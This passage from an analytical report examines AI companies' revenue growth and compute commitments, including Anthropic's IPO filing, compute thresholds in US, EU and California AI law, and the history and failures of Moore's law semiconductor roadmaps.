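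The two companies' combined revenue grew faster than either company's forecasts for the rest of the decade implied. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. Those figures correspond to growth of 3.1x, 4.7x and 7.5x a year. Growth sped up as the companies got larger, whereas most companies' growth slows.

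You and Bye calculated that if revenue only tripled every year from there, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. They called the calculation very naive and "not really a reasonable forecast", and used it to show that growth must either slow within six years or transform the economy. They also gave reasons to treat the figures as rough. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share, which makes Anthropic look larger. Combined revenue also nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, so growth may have slowed during the year.

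### The cost of guessing wrong

A company has to order compute before it knows what customers will buy. Friar wrote that companies must commit years in advance, and Amodei has warned that a company that overestimates demand could go bankrupt.

Suppose compute costs a company 48% of its revenue, as it did Anthropic in mid-2026, and the company expects revenue to grow 4x a year. It orders enough capacity to keep that share constant, and it has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. The table shows how much its compute bill rises as a share of revenue if growth is lower than expected.

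| Actual revenue growth per year | Bill after one year | Bill after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 48% | 48% |
| 3x | 64% | 85% |
| 2x | 96% | 192% |
| 1.5x | 128% | 341% |

In this case, a company whose revenue doubled every year would barely cover its compute after one year, with nothing left for staff. After two years it would owe almost twice its revenue, even though such growth would normally count as a great success. The gap between planned and actual growth compounds every year, as it does in forecasts of training compute. Ordering only one year ahead limits the loss, but suppliers do not always sell on those terms.

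The opposite mistake is to order too little. If a company plans for demand to grow 4x in a year and it grows 8x, the company can serve only half of it, and some customers will go to a competitor. This is roughly what happened in 2026. Extending 2024's growth from the start of 2026 would have put Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue at about $61 billion by mid-August, and extending 2025's faster growth would have put it at about $79 billion. The actual figure was $105 billion, so a company that relied on either trend would have bought too little capacity.

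Supply could not catch up quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5x a year, while the two companies' revenue was growing at a rate of 7.5x. Revenue only approximates the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for), because prices and the mix of models also change, but either would have to change a great deal to close a gap that wide.

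Anthropic had the most trouble meeting demand. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would have multiplied it more than 80 times over a full year. It had too little compute to support that growth, so it rationed customers' use of its models. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* connects the shortage to new orders for gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and for a large data center tied to Elon Musk's companies.

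The $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May was partly a response to the shortage. Anthropic cited existing demand, saying the money would help it "serve the historic demand we are experiencing". The investors included cloud companies, which contributed $15 billion they had already promised, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, all of which gain when AI companies buy more hardware. One investor, Situational Awareness LP, openly relied in part on an extrapolated compute curve. The fund is run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and named after his 2024 essays, which extended the compute trend to a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

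### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic published its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public, on October 26. It gives the fullest public account of how an AI company's orders compare with its income. Anthropic warns in the filing that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

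Estimates of the compute orders in Anthropic's IPO filing vary, largely with whether they include leased equipment and the most recent contracts. A draft of the filing seen in September put the bill at $518 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Forlini counts $417 billion in contracts that begin in 2026 or 2027, plus $125-150 billion in contracts that begin between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Parekh's total is about $800 billion.

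Anthropic's spending commitments are much firmer than its revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven agreements with suppliers worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value, or $441 billion. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services as of June. Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments to suppliers were about 40 times that amount.

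At the end of June Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly all of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It received about $91.6 billion from that sale and another $26 billion from a private one, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Even if it had spent none of the cash it held in June, the total of about $249 billion would cover little more than half of the orders it cannot cancel, and the rest has to come from customers.

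Whether that is reckless depends on the growth rate implied by the orders. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from Anthropic's deals that the company's capacity would rise from 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, or about 1.7x to 2x a year. It cautioned that the timing was imprecise. Anthropic's compute spending is currently growing 4x a year, a rate that would take capacity from 2 gigawatts to 32 in two years. Compute grows faster than gigawatts, but Anthropic still appears to have ordered well below its recent trend.

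Anthropic would also need more revenue to pay for its orders. If it paid the $630 billion evenly over six years, it would spend $105 billion a year on compute, nearly five times its mid-2026 rate. Its other operating costs were then running at about $20 billion a year. If those costs stayed the same, it would need about $125 billion of revenue in each of the six years to break even, 1.9 times the $67 billion annual rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026.

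At the third quarter's pace of 45% a quarter, that would take five months. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) conservatively estimated that existing customers alone raised their spending by 40% a year, and at that rate it would take just under two years. The contracts run from one to 20 years, and uneven payments could be much harder to meet than this calculation suggests. Still, the orders would be affordable under a wide range of growth rates. They would become dangerous if revenue stopped growing or fell, for example because competitors forced Anthropic to cut its prices, a risk it names in the filing.

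Anthropic would have greatly overestimated its revenue if it had extrapolated from its best quarter. Revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, to $11.6 billion. Another 2.5-fold rise would have brought third-quarter revenue to nearly $29 billion, but it was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to stronger competition and customers' dissatisfaction with some of Anthropic's models, and expects growth to pick up again. Anthropic told investors to expect revenue growth to decline over time.

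Slower growth seems to have lowered the price investors would pay for Anthropic, though the company still raised more than $100 billion. Shortly before the sale, some investors had talked of a valuation of $2 trillion, but after the slower third quarter Parekh found them discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the final price implied a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was still above the range Anthropic had set.

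Competition explains much of the spending that customer demand does not. Kahn puts Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development compute. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the quarterly totals in the filing and may be the whole compute bill. Even then, serving customers took only about a quarter of it. Most of Anthropic's compute went into building future models, and a company's spending on those depends heavily on what its competitors are building. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

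Suppliers' willingness to provide financing explains more. Broadcom is backing $42 billion of potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and buy its models. Such arrangements let a company order more than its own cash would allow, and the same money is counted several times, as an investment, then as a cloud company's sale, and sometimes as Anthropic's revenue. The arrangements only partly resemble the investment bubbles that Biggs describes, because most of Anthropic's 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year had nothing to gain from its share price.

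Some of the contracts let a company back out if its forecast is wrong. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement for capacity at SpaceX's data centers runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could drop the capacity if demand fell, but SpaceX could also withdraw it during another shortage, and Anthropic would then have to ration its customers' usage again.

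## Which public bodies acted on the compute trend?

In 2019, OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, reasoning that some of that research was clearly becoming more computationally intensive and therefore more expensive. But in a 2022 report, CSET responded to the same trend by prioritizing algorithms and skilled people over compute. Governments have since paid for some academic compute, but compute growth has had more influence on laws that apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations.

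### The National AI Research Resource

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, to set up a task force on a shared computing resource for AI researchers. The twelve-member task force started work in June 2021 and published its plan in January 2023. OpenAI's advice came out before the Act, so it could have influenced Congress, but the plan contains little evidence that the growth rate of compute mattered.

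The covering letter and executive summary of the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) base their argument on unequal access, saying that researchers outside rich companies and universities often could not get the computing power and data that leading work required. The summary calls this divide "large and growing" but gives no rate of growth, and the argument would hold even if the divide were stable.

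The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $750 million every two years for new computers, data and other resources. It based these sums on recent prices, researchers' current needs and the expected growth of the AI research community, not on growth in the compute used per model. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, so each $750 million round would buy about 2.2 times as much compute as the last. The compute used in the largest language model training runs grows 25-fold in the same two years. To keep academics at a fixed distance from the frontier, the budget would have had to rise steeply.

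President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told NSF to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days, and NSF did so in January 2024. The permanent version has come slowly. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF announced an operations center, to be run jointly by the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin. A month earlier, NSF had started a $100 million program of regional computing hubs, initially ten of them (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The program's budget is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for three days of computing capacity.

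### Laws with a fixed threshold

Biden's order also set the first of the compute thresholds. It required companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government on their safety tests and security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so deserves extra scrutiny, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, returned to a threshold of 10^26. Developers of models above that level must publish a basic report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to National Law Review's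 *California's SB 53* (2026), these duties took effect on January 1, 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | The Commerce Department could |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force | The European Commission |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed | A new state board would have set the scope |
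| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislators received before a hearing on the bill, gives the clearest statement of expected growth. Citing the International AI Safety Report, it projected that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much compute as was used in 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. That is growth of about 4.6x a year until 2026 and 3.2x a year after that. If the 2023 baseline is GPT-4, the largest models of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27 operations, 20 times the bill's threshold.

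The committee used this projection to help make the case for acting, by showing how heavily companies were betting on scale, but it did not derive the 10^26 threshold from it. That number seems to have come from earlier rules. The committee named SB 1047, the EU Act and a report by the governor's expert working group as the bill's inspirations, and nothing in its analysis suggests that it would have proposed a different threshold if it had expected growth of 3x a year.

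The drafters expected the threshold to need changing. It might need to rise because, as frontier runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, or fall because, as training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less compute. The EU Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for adjustment, and the Assembly committee also stressed efficiency. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend definitions that keep the law focused on models "at the frontier" and spare smaller companies behind it, which favors a higher threshold.

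The European Commission has the most freedom to respond. It can amend the threshold, and it can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on factors such as test results, training cost or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert it to such models. In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change who the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, so the Department of Technology can only advise on changes.

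Because $100 million buys more compute as chips improve, the effective compute threshold set by SB 1047's cost condition would eventually have risen about 1.5x a year. With the largest training runs growing 5x a year, it would still have fallen steadily behind the frontier.

### When should a model have crossed 10^26?

The time a growing quantity takes to reach a fixed threshold is

t = log(L / C₀) / log g

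where L is the threshold, C₀ the compute of today's largest model and g the annual growth factor.

A legislator who adopted a 10^26-operation rule in May 2018 and trusted the 2018 trend would have expected the rule to start applying in about two years. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations to train in 2012, and reaching 10^26 from there takes 27.7 doublings. At 3.4 months each, that is 94 months, which leads to mid-2020. The first model that Epoch AI puts above the threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, almost seven years after May 2018.

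The next table starts instead from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023.

| Growth per year after GPT-4 | Crosses 10^26 | Crosses 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5x (OpenAI's 2018 rate) | November 2023 | October 2024 |
| 5x (Epoch AI's current rate) | March 2024 | August 2025 |
| 3.3x (Epoch AI's rate after 2018, with AlphaGo outliers) | July 2024 | June 2026 |
| 1.4x (Moore's law) | November 2027 | September 2034 |
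| What happened | February 2025 | No known run |

At the 2018 growth rate, a model would have passed the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations within weeks of Biden signing it. At the pace of Moore's law, no model would have passed it for four years. Growth of 5x a year puts the crossing in March 2024, eleven months too early, but the same trend reaches 4.7 × 10^26 operations by February 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. The actual crossing came later than the trend because the compute used to train the largest models grows in jumps, and no known model landed between 10^26 and Grok-3's level in the intervening year.

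Trump revoked the order before the release of any model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations. While in force, the order still applied to companies that were planning or had started a training run of that size.

The next tenfold increase in training compute is taking longer than the 5x trend implies. In Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that no new pre-training run of 10^27 operations would appear until 2027. He thought such a run would occupy at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs for months, while the company also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

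### How many models will the laws cover?

A regulator also has to know how many more models will cross a compute threshold after the first. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects this number. It first estimates the largest training run of each future year from spending on hardware, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute used for other models will be distributed below that maximum as it has been since 2010, extrapolates the number of notable models released each year, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

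In the median scenario, training compute keeps growing 4.6x a year and the number of notable models rises 18% a year. The other two scenarios vary spending, the number of models, and how many come close to the largest run.

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
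| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI first assumed a $300 billion cluster in the median scenario, but lowered the figure after finding that the projected training runs together would need too much electricity. The count also depends less on the frontier's growth rate as time passes. A run of 10^26 operations was at the frontier in 2025 but would be about average by 2030, so the total depends mostly on how many companies train ordinary large models.

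*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast from a month earlier, predicts fewer models. Its median is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027, compared with Epoch AI's median of about 80 for the end of 2027. It projects 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Its method gave 23 such models at the end of 2024, close to the 24 Epoch AI had found, though matching the starting year is a much easier test than forecasting four years ahead.

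The public count is far below either forecast. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Adding Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, brings the count to three. But eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the list omits more than a year of releases. Three is therefore a minimum, and it is not enough to judge whether the median of 30 was too high.

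Compute estimates for individual models near the threshold are just as uncertain. Epoch AI thinks training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the Californian threshold, and it puts this estimate in its least certain category. The developer knows the total, but an outsider often cannot tell whether the law applies.

### Do fixed thresholds go out of date?

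Critics object that the link between compute and danger keeps changing. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, argues that definitions based on training operations might not be sustainable because new designs make training more efficient. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms improve by 1.8x to 5.3x a year. At those rates, a developer could match the performance of a three-year-old 10^26 model with between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations, far below California's threshold.

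Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, and that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models would fall below SB 53's threshold, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American models. That is a real gap, but the law is aimed more at models that could help build a weapon than at models that are easy to hijack. The Legislature conceded in the law that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need to legislate further.

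The shift from pre-training to post-training let GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5, but developers cannot avoid SB 53's threshold by moving compute from one stage to the other. The law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU Act also counts compute used to generate training data. Neither threshold includes the compute a reasoning model uses to answer questions.

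Defenders of compute thresholds rely partly on practicality. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with test results, and a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but, as Claude Opus 4 shows, poorly on the third.

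They also reply that governments can revise the threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but the Legislature does not have to adopt them. Epoch AI suggests that regulators either prepare for hundreds of models or use a threshold that rises over time. Lawmakers could, for example, set it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, so that it rose as the largest runs grew, without new legislation. Developers would then lose some of the advance notice that makes compute thresholds attractive, because a rival's larger run could change whether the law covered their own model while they were still training it.

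## Why did semiconductor roadmaps hold for decades, and where did they fail?

The chip industry planned around a growth curve decades before AI companies did. That curve, Moore's law, began much like OpenAI's compute trend, as a line through a handful of points. From the late 1980s, the industry turned it into detailed shared plans called roadmaps. Engineers met some roadmap targets years early and missed others by a wide margin.

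### A line through five points

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components, such as transistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of processing the silicon, but it also makes a flaw that ruins the chip more likely. At any given time, therefore, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

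According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, adds that the last point was a chip Fairchild had not yet released. The line starts at a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen yearly doublings bring it to 65,536 components in 1975. Moore extrapolated about twice as far ahead as his data reached back, and he called the rate beyond the short term "a bit more uncertain".

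Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth since 1959 into three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and circuit designs that wasted less space for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore, by then at Intel, thought that better design could add only another factor of four, because the newest memory chips wasted almost no space. The other two causes had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. He forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which over ten years means 32-fold growth, compared with 1,024-fold if the number doubled every year.

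Moore got the slope right by asking what had caused the trend and whether each cause could continue, but he was also partly lucky. Mollick reports that the memory chips Moore had in mind failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them. Growth slowed almost at once instead of around 1980, and later chips held fewer components than Moore had predicted.

Moore also chose his data to show the most complex chips the industry could make, much as OpenAI chose results that used a lot of compute for their time. His 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that hardly any products from those years had come close to the limit of complexity. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining how Moore had selected the data. Mollick thinks these articles did much to make Moore's law look exact.

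Accounts differ on the doubling time. Mollick measured the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months. He could not trace the popular figure of 18 months to any source. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, connects that figure to memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled about every three years. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold growth, while doubling every 26 months gives about 25-fold.

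### How the roadmaps worked

The industry measures its progress in technology nodes, which are generations of manufacturing equipment. Each node shrinks the smallest features on a chip by about 30%, which halves the area of a transistor. A node needs new lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, as well as new light-sensitive chemicals, cleaning methods and measuring instruments, and different companies make these. A supplier that is ready early has nobody to sell to, and one late supplier can hold up everyone else.

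Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, writes that before roadmaps existed, chipmakers planned around Moore's law because they expected their competitors to do so, even though that schedule did not necessarily give them the highest profit. In 1987, alarmed by Japanese competition, the U.S. government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. The consortium started the first industry-wide roadmaps.

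*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how the roadmapping process worked at a workshop in Texas in November 1992. Spencer and Seidel both worked at SEMATECH, so they had an interest in the process succeeding. Moore chaired the meeting, which brought together about 200 people from companies, universities and government. The organizers first drew up a table of targets for each generation of chips, three years apart, up to 2007. It listed feature size, memory per chip, cost per square centimeter and the diameter of the wafer (the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips).

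Eleven working groups, each covering a field such as lithography or packaging, then worked out what their field would have to achieve to meet the targets in the table. They circulated drafts and compared them, because a change in one field often affected another. The organizers also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allowing 35% for lithography and 25% for wiring and etching. They published the results worldwide for free. The process cost about $1 million a year.

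The groups also identified the targets that nobody knew how to meet. In later editions they marked these in red because they had no "known manufacturable solutions", according to *executive summary* (2010), a blogger's notes on the 2009 roadmap. Suppliers and research funders could see from the red entries where a breakthrough would have customers, and roughly when.

The roadmaps changed decisions. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the U.S. government used it to help set research priorities. After the 1992 groups concluded that the industry was neglecting chip design, testing and packaging, SEMATECH's board ordered new work on them in 1993.

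A roadmap could help make its own forecast come true. Suppose it gives 2001 as the date for a certain feature size. A lithography company that expects chipmakers to want machines that year starts developing them several years earlier. A chemical company does the same, and a chipmaker that expects both to deliver starts building a factory. If enough of them trust the date, the technology is ready in 2001.

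In 1994 the roadmap's organizers assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years, with chip complexity quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on when or how the growth would slow, so the organizers kept the assumption.

The roadmap became international in 1998, when industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the American one. In a talk on the 2003 edition, Zeitzoff counted more than 800 contributing experts and said that its projections assumed the industry would meet "key Moore's Law targets". *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) presents the roadmap both as a prediction of the industry's main trends over 15 years and as guidance for extending the industry's past progress, so a reader could not tell whether a number in the roadmap's tables was a forecast or a goal.

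The last international roadmap came out in 2016. The engineers' association IEEE then started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which gives more weight to whole computer systems. Flamm puts the effective end earlier. He regards the 2012 edition, which he calls incomplete, as the last official one, and notes that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then.

### Why the pace quickened in the 1990s

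In 1992 SEMATECH set out to cut the interval between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap kept the three-year interval and scheduled the 250-nanometer node for 1998, but the industry reached it a year early. The 1997 edition adopted two-year intervals. Semiconductor Digest reports that the 1999 edition scheduled the 130-nanometer node for 2002 and the 100-nanometer node for 2005. By 2001 the industry had already reached 130 nanometers, and the roadmap committee moved the 100-nanometer target from 2005 to 2003.

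Prices also fell faster. Flamm calculated that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. For the most common memory chips, the annual decline went from 8% to 53%.

If each node halves the area of a transistor, a new node every three years from 1995 to 2014 would increase density about 80-fold, and a new node every two years about 720-fold. The faster pace could therefore have made density at most nine times higher by the end of those 19 years.

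Flamm credits the roadmap with much of the acceleration, though as a Defense Department official he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. His later study describes a rival cause, Intel's effort to catch up with the memory makers in manufacturing. Intel had fallen up to three years behind them after it gave up making memory chips in 1985. It drew level in 1997 by moving to a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three. Intel might well have kept up that pace without any roadmap. While it was behind, it could presumably buy machines already developed for the memory makers, but once it caught up, it needed suppliers to speed up too, and a shared schedule could help with that.

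Flamm attributes about half of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter intervals. The shorter intervals would then account for only 8% to 17% of the total fall.

The industry kept beating the roadmaps' published dates, so those dates did not set the pace by themselves. Successive roadmaps forecast a return to three-year intervals, which some in the industry wanted because the two-year cycle was expensive. Flamm explains that this did not happen because a company that slowed down would gain no advantage if its rivals also slowed, and could lose heavily if they did not. These forecasts of slower progress may have been self-defeating, because they gave every company a date to beat.

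### Targets the industry missed

Forecasts of feature size were often too cautious. Forecasts of clock speed, new equipment and, in the end, Intel's schedule were too optimistic.

| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed in 2010 | 11.5 GHz (2001 roadmap); 15.1 GHz (2003 roadmap) | Intel's fastest chips ran at 4 GHz or less |
| Processor clock speed in 2016 | 28.8 GHz (2001 roadmap) | About 4 GHz at Intel |
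| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | A candidate technology for about 2010 | Volume production from 2018–2019 |
| Wafers 450 mm across | Pilot lines in 2012, production in 2014–2016 | None by 2020 |
| Intel's 10-nanometer node | 2016, at Intel's two-year pace | 2019 |

The roadmap groups raised their forecasts of processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, shortly before the growth stopped. The 1999 edition forecast 4.15 gigahertz (GHz), or 4.15 billion steps per second, for 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). The 2001 table in Kahng (2002) gives 5.2 GHz for the same year. Zeitzoff's table for the 2003 edition reaches 53.2 GHz in 2018. Clock speeds stalled in 2003 and 2004, and in December 2006 Naffziger (2006) gave engineers a talk on why the gains had leveled off. The fastest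 chip Flamm mentions, a 2012 IBM mainframe processor, ran at 5.5 GHz.

The cause was heat. Under the rule that engineers had relied on, shrinking a transistor's length by 30% let it switch about 40% faster on half the power. Because it also took up half the area, the heat from each square millimeter stayed the same. The rule works only if the voltage falls as the transistors shrink. The power that a chip uses for switching, per unit of area, is roughly proportional to

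N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors in that area, C the electrical capacitance of each (which shrinks with its size), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In the 2003 table, the spacing of the wires falls from 100 to 45 nanometers between 2003 and 2010, which implies 4.9 times as many transistors in the same area, each with about 0.45 times the capacitance. Clock speed rises 5.1-fold, but voltage falls only from 1.2 to 1.0 volts. Multiplying these changes gives nearly eight times as much heat from each square millimeter, if the same share of transistors switches at every step. Chipmakers could not remove that much heat at a reasonable cost. The targets for density, voltage and speed, printed in the same table, were hard to meet together.

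Transistors continued to shrink. In July 2005 Bob Doering, an American member of the roadmap committee, called the next edition's proposed targets "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only when programmers can divide the work among them. Flamm found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on a standard set of tests rose 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, but only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. A planner who forecast computer speed from transistor counts would have been badly wrong.

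Forecasts for lithography failed differently, because engineers kept predicting that ordinary light would soon reach its limit. Mollick notes that in the late 1970s many thought it would stop being useful by the mid-1980s. In 1987, SEMATECH's planners considered X-rays for the 350-nanometer node, but in 1994 the industry decided an existing ultraviolet method would do. The 2005 roadmap listed extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, as a candidate for features of 45 nanometers and below, according to Ishiuchi (2006), who chaired the Japanese roadmap committee. The timetable put those features in 2010. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC brought extreme ultraviolet lithography into volume production only in 2018 and 2019.

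That miss was less serious than it looks, because extreme ultraviolet was only one of several candidates. The same list included the existing 193-nanometer light as a possibility down to 22 nanometers, and chipmakers did extend its use by printing some patterns in several steps. They stayed close to the curve for years without the extreme ultraviolet machines that many had expected to need. A roadmap could thus predict the date of a node correctly even when it was wrong about how the industry would reach it.

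The move to 450 mm wafers was a clearer failure of coordination. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so it would spread many processing costs over more chips. The 1994 roadmap had correctly set the move to 300 mm wafers for the generations from 180 to 130 nanometers. The move to 450 mm also had shared dates. Allan (2010), a presentation on the 2009 roadmap, scheduled pilot lines for 2012 and production for 2014–2016. The move never happened, probably because equipment makers would have had to redesign their machines for the few chipmakers large enough to want the new size. Intel had counted on larger wafers to hold down costs at 22 nanometers. By its own figures, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014.

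Intel then fell behind its own schedule. It had built the two-year pace into its marketing in 2007 under the name "tick-tock", and it shipped a new node every two years through 2014. The next node, at 10 nanometers, took about five years, and Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report. Even before that, density had grown more slowly than the schedule suggested. By Intel's figures, the average area of a transistor fell 38% at each node from 130 to 22 nanometers, instead of the 50% needed to double density. At that rate, density doubles every 2.9 years. Flamm found it puzzling that the reduction was identical at five successive nodes, and he suspects that Intel took the numbers from a long-run trend instead of measuring them.

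Cost per transistor also stopped falling reliably for companies that pay others to make their chips. Nvidia and AMD, the two main designers of graphics processors, skipped the 20-nanometer node and went five years, from 2011 to 2016, without moving to a new one.

### What it cost to stay on the curve

Each doubling of transistor counts became harder to achieve, which a chart of the counts does not show. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

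In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average earnings of male college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grew 35% a year throughout, doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, so each researcher's contribution to that constant growth fell to an eighteenth of what it had been, a decline of about 6.8% a year.

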